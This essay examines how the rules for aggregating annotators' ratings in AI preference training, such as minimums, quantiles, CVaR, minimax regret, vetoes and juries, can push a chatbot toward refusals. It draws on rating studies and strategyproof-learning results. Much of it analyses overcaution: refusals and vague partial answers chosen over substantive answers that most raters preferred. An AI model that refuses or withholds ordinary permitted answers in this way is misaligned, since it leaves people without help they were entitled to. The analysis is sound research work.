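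A developer can also reserve risk aversion for high-stakes prompts and maximize the mean elsewhere. Suppose 20 prompts in 1,000 are high-stakes, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The system is then cautious on 18 of the high-stakes prompts and unnecessarily cautious on 49 others, compared with 980 if it were cautious everywhere. The two high-stakes prompts that the filter misses go unprotected. A filter that reacts to words such as "overdose" or to the name of a religion will also wrongly flag prompts from the same people who already get too many refusals, so its error rate for them matters more than its average error rate.

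All these remedies work better when the candidate responses include something between a full answer and a refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague partial answer because people minded it least. However, they define it as a deliberately incomplete answer that doesn't say anything is missing, so a reader may take it for the whole answer. Offering related information while openly declining the rest lowered satisfaction about twice as much as the vague answer did, but the person at least learns that they need to look elsewhere.

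## When the most restrictive annotators decide

Cautious rules also give more power to the annotators who score a response lowest. If a rule ranks responses by their lowest score, that score alone sets a response's value. In the ten-annotator table, the eight could double their scores for the direct answer (A) without changing the choice. One dissenter would have the same effect as two. If nine people scored A at 9 and one scored it 1, A would still lose to a refusal that nobody scored below 2.

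Under a low-quantile rule, a group of annotators can veto a response only if the group is large enough. If a share q of the annotators score a response at 1, its q-quantile is 1, whatever scores the others give. At the 1% level, this takes ten people in a panel of 1,000, but only one in a panel of 100 or fewer. CVaR can give objectors more than their proportional weight while still counting some of the other annotators' scores. If one annotator in ten objects, a 30% CVaR gives the objectors a third of the weight.

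Any annotator can use this power, including those who hate refusals. It favors restrictive annotators, who give substantive answers low scores, if refusals get fewer very low scores than answers do.

### Random error and panel size

The lowest score is also unusually likely to be a mistake. Suppose annotators all have the same opinion of a response, and their scores differ only by random, normally distributed error. The chance that at least one of n scores falls more than z standard deviations below the mean is 1 − Φ(z)ⁿ, which grows with n. The expected lowest score is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 annotators, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

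If every response had the same amount of error, the minimums would tend to fall by similar amounts and their order would usually stay the same. But some responses are harder to score. Suppose everyone thinks an answer deserves a 7 and a refusal a 4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 for the answer, which takes some judgment to score, and 0.25 for the refusal.

| Annotators | Expected lowest score for the answer | Expected lowest score for the refusal |
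|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The minimum usually picks the answer when the panel has 10 people and the refusal when it has 1,000, although everyone in both panels thinks the answer is 3 points better. A developer who hires more annotators to get better data would make the system stricter without any change in people's values.

A larger panel is also more likely to include someone with an unusual objection. If one person in 200 would give an answer the lowest possible score, a panel of 10 has a 5% chance of including such a person. The chance is 39% for a panel of 100 and over 99% for a panel of 1,000.

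A fixed quantile mostly avoids this drift. If annotators differ only by random error, the 10% quantile settles at a fixed distance below the mean as the panel grows, and the number of people needed for a veto grows in proportion to the panel's size.

### Who gives the strictest ratings

Most preference datasets have too few ratings per response to show who the strict raters are. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. In their conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 of these raters for careless work. In the other part, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

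The remaining 104 raters of the 350 conversations chose "unsafe" in 33% of ratings, "safe" in just over 60% and "unsure" in 6%. With a panel this large, almost any conversation would fail a minimum rule. If only one person in twenty would call a conversation unsafe, the chance that at least one of 104 raters does so is 99.5%.

The dataset also applies a kind of minimum within each person's answers. A rater's overall verdict is "unsafe" if they answer "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater had an independent 1% chance of answering "yes" by mistake on each question, about 15% of their verdicts on harmless conversations would be "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

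Strict raters can also be right. Safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that most people missed, or they may just apply a stricter standard.

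Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed ratings by 252 people of 1,340 conversations from both parts of the data. They used multilevel models to estimate the effects of the rater, the conversation and the rater's demographic group together. Neither race nor gender alone clearly predicted how strict raters were, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women had about half the odds of doing so that White men had. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about its direction.

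Strictness also depended on the conversation. In one exchange, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. If so, averaging over a mostly White panel would obscure the judgment of the raters with the most reason to recognize the threat.

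Estimates for small groups are very uncertain. Ten raters identified as Indigenous. Of these, the raters with no more than a high school education had estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe that were 3.1 times those of White raters. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, so they could have been slightly more lenient than White raters.

### Group differences and trained models

A more recent paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, for the 2026 AAAI conference), also measured how the ratings affect a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety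 training.

Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe odds, not average scores. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, so a group that was stricter about one quality was not necessarily stricter about others.

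Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. These effects are real but small, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's α within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because women disagreed with one another, a rule that let women veto toxic answers, for example, would also have to specify which women decide.

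The same study compared ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much each one reduced toxicity relative to the untrained models.

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept separately | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information about safety. But averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, so the result is mainly evidence against discarding ratings. It doesn't support a veto or extra weight for low scores. The full-agreement condition probably did badly partly because raters disagreed about some 85% of the responses, which would leave little to train on.

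### Exaggerated scores

People who know that low scores strongly affect which response is chosen have a reason to exaggerate. In the ten-annotator table, minimax regret selects B, the answer with several views, when everyone scores honestly. The two dissenters prefer C, the refusal, which they score 5. If they report 10 instead, they appear to lose much more from any other response.

| Largest regret | A: direct answer | B: several views | C: refusal | Choice |
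|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 4 | 2 | 5 | B |
| Dissenters report 10 for C | 9 | 7 | 5 | C |
| The eight also report 1 for C | 9 | 7 | 8 | B |
| Both sides exaggerate fully | 9 | 9 | 9 | Tie |

The lie raises the dissenters' true score from 3 to 5 and lowers the majority's from 7 to 4. Any reported score above 8 would have been enough. The eight in the majority can respond by claiming to hate the refusal, which restores B. In the last row, the dissenters give A and B a 1 and C a 10, and the eight do the opposite. The scores then show which side people are on but not how much they care, and the rule can't choose.

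The minimum rule also gives the majority a reason to lie, since one of the eight can change the rule's choice from C to B by scoring C at 2. Even the mean can be manipulated. If the two dissenters report 10 for B instead of 3, B's mean rises to 7.6 and exceeds A's 7.4.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that this problem affects MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a policy for the worst-off group. The paper's example has two annotators and two responses that differ in two features, which could be detail and warnings.

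| Response | Detail | Warnings | Annotator 1's value | Annotator 2's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Annotator 1 cares only about detail, while Annotator 2 weights detail and warnings equally. If both answer honestly, the method picks the first response because its lowest value to either annotator, 0.5, is the highest. If Annotator 1 instead answers every comparison as if they hated warnings as much as they like detail, the first response seems to be worth nothing to them. The method then picks the second response, and the true value of the chosen response to Annotator 1 rises to 0.75.

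A method that maximizes average reward can do much worse. In another of the paper's examples, all annotators but one mildly prefer the same response. The remaining annotator slightly prefers a rival response that has a lot of some feature nobody cares about. By pretending to value that feature highly, this annotator gets the rival chosen, and average welfare falls from close to its maximum to almost zero. This is a constructed worst case, and the paper contains no experiments. Paid annotators who rate random prompts also have little reason to plan this kind of manipulation. The risk seems more realistic for public feedback on a widely used chatbot, where an organized group could agree on what to report.

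### What strategyproof learning costs

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory and its extension to rules that use chance. When there are more than two options, a strategyproof rule has to follow one annotator, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice gives them 9.9 in total, while a rule that follows one annotator gives them about 1. A rule limited to two options will usually leave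 out the shared choice when there are many options.

The result is weaker if the developer can rule out some kinds of preferences. Suppose responses lie on a single scale, such as how much detail to give, and everyone likes a response less the further it is from their favorite. The developer can then ask people only for their favorite level and take the median. Someone above the median can't raise it by claiming to be further above, and claiming to be below it can only move it further from their favorite. The same reasoning applies to any fixed rank among the reported favorites, including the lowest, so a rule can be cautious without rewarding lies. But such a rule ignores how much people care, and in the ten-annotator table it could never pick B, which is nobody's favorite.

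Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to responses with many features. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. The bound on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This guarantee assumes that a policy can set each feature independently, which seems unrealistic for language, since adding detail to dangerous instructions also makes them more harmful.

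They also claim that the policy approaches the best average welfare as annotators and comparisons increase. This requires the median annotator to be close to the average one, which isn't true when opinion is lopsided. In the ten-annotator table, A's median is 9 and its mean is 7.4. The median picks A whatever the two dissenters report. This is the main difficulty with using medians here, because protecting a small minority requires giving its reports some influence, which it can then misuse.

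### Protection and deadlock

The case for a veto is strongest when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. In the college admissions example, low-income students could veto answers that leave out the Pell Grant, and a majority that finds the grant slightly boring would lose little.

How the developer measures the scores determines whether the students get the veto. In the earlier example, mentioning the grant takes 1 unit from high-income users and gives 20 to low-income students. If leaving the grant out counts as zero for everyone, mentioning it has a minimum score of −1, so the minimum rule leaves it out and gives the veto to the bored majority. Minimax regret mentions it, because leaving it out would make the students 20 units worse off, while mentioning it makes the others only 1 unit worse off. The minimum rule protects the people with the most at stake only if the scores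 reflect how much they stand to gain or lose.

The same power lets one group impose its tastes, such as a dislike of long answers, swearing or any mention of alcohol, on people who don't share them.

Groups with opposite objections can block every substantive answer. Suppose two annotators in ten give a 1 to any answer that mentions a disputed claim, and two others give a 1 to any answer that leaves it out. Everyone gives a 9 to the answers they don't object to, and a 4 to a refusal. Both answers have a mean of 7.4, and each annotator would give at least one of them a 9, but the refusal is chosen because it has the highest minimum score. More groups make this worse. If each of 20 groups objected independently to 10% of possible answers, only 12% of answers would draw no objection, and with 50 groups only 0.5% would.

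Part of the deadlock comes from applying the minimum to each response separately. Under a policy that gives each of the two answers half the time, all four objectors would average 5, more than the refusal's 4, and the other six people would always get a 9. Maximin over people's average scores would therefore rank this policy above refusing, even though half the time each objector would still get an answer they hate.

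### Group size, trimming and shrinkage

One remedy is to give vetoes only to groups above a minimum size, because averaging the scores of a group's members reduces random error. With ten groups of 25 annotators whose scores differ only by random error, the expected lowest group average is 0.3 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.5 for the lowest of ten individual scores. A minimum number of raters works better than a minimum share of the population, because a group that makes up 1% of a panel of 10,000 still has 100 members. Requiring a large share would exclude small minorities even when the data about them are good.

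The group must also share a distinct view. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) test this by comparing how much a group's members agree with each other and how much they agree with outsiders. The ratio of the first to the second is about 1 if membership makes no difference and higher if the group shares a distinct view. To check that the result isn't chance, they shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and count how often a random group scores as high. Testing many groups is likely to produce some false positives, so they also report corrected results. The test can't show whether a shared view deserves protection, and an organized campaign would probably pass it.

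Trimming discards some of the lowest scores before taking the minimum. In the ten-annotator table, dropping each response's lowest score leaves the choice at C, because there are two dissenters. Dropping the lowest two removes all of the dissenters' influence and changes the choice to A. Trimming is equivalent to using a higher quantile, and it treats careless ratings and sincere objections the same way.

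Removing unreliable raters is more precise, as long as reliability isn't judged by agreement with the majority. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, but inspected their response patterns by hand before removing anyone. A developer who automated the removal could exclude the minority the rule was meant to protect.

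Shrinkage keeps everyone's scores but trusts small groups less. It replaces a group's average with

overall mean + w × (group's mean − overall mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true opinion between groups, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group, and m is the number of members. The weight w approaches 1 as the group grows. The multilevel models that Homan and colleagues used make a similar adjustment automatically.

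Suppose τ and σ are both 2 in the ten-annotator table. The weight is then 0.67 for the two dissenters and 0.89 for the other eight. The lowest group scores become 3.1 for A, 4.07 for B and 4.02 for C, so maximin narrowly picks B over C, the refusal. With a hundred annotators split the same way, the dissenters' weight rises to 0.95 and maximin picks C again.

Shrinkage therefore removes the part of a veto that comes from having too little data and leaves a well-measured objection almost intact, so it seems better than trimming. But it treats a poorly sampled group as if it were like everyone else, so a minority that the developer barely recruited loses protection. The remedy is to recruit more people from that group. Homan and colleagues recommend large, diverse panels, and suggest having each person rate fewer items if the budget is tight.

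### Stated harms and open juries

A developer can also limit vetoes to stated kinds of harm, such as instructions for violence. Annotators would still score answers for length, tone and taste, but those scores would count only toward an average and could not block an answer.

The developer can guard against mistakes by requiring two people to name the same harm. Suppose ten raters each answer 16 questions about a harmless response and tick "yes" by mistake 1% of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken "yes" is about 80%, but the chance that two people tick "yes" on the same question is only about 7%. Two people can still coordinate, and strategic annotators will learn which answers get the result they want.

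Someone also has to write the list of harms, and people may disagree about its categories as much as they do about the answers. The DICES questions count a reply as unsafe if it engages in a controversial political topic. A veto on that ground would stop a chatbot from discussing such topics at all. A short list of serious harms seems safer than a long one, since every added category gives annotators another reason to block ordinary answers.

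Another approach is to choose openly whose judgments count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classification system in which a developer composes a jury, for instance by reserving a number of seats for annotators with given characteristics. The system learns to predict each annotator's judgment. For each new item, it repeatedly draws jurors to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted judgments, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

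If a developer used such juries to score the three responses in the ten-annotator table, A would have the highest average score when the dissenters held less than half the seats, B when they held between half and 60%, and C when they held more. The dissenters make up 20% of the annotators, so A would still win if they held a proportional share of the seats. A developer who wants to protect them has to give them more than that share, and other people can see and dispute that decision. Choosing a quantile of 1% or 10% also determines how much power a minority has, but few users would recognize it as a decision about representation.

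With a jury, the developer still picks the jurors' characteristics, and because agreement within demographic groups is low, two juries with the same composition may judge quite differently. Taking the median over many draws makes the verdict stable but hides that variation. The system also needs enough ratings from each annotator to predict their judgments, which is hard when each person rates only five responses, as in the study by Ali and colleagues. Because the verdict is built from averages, no juror has a veto, so a developer who wants an absolute bar on some harm has to add it separately.
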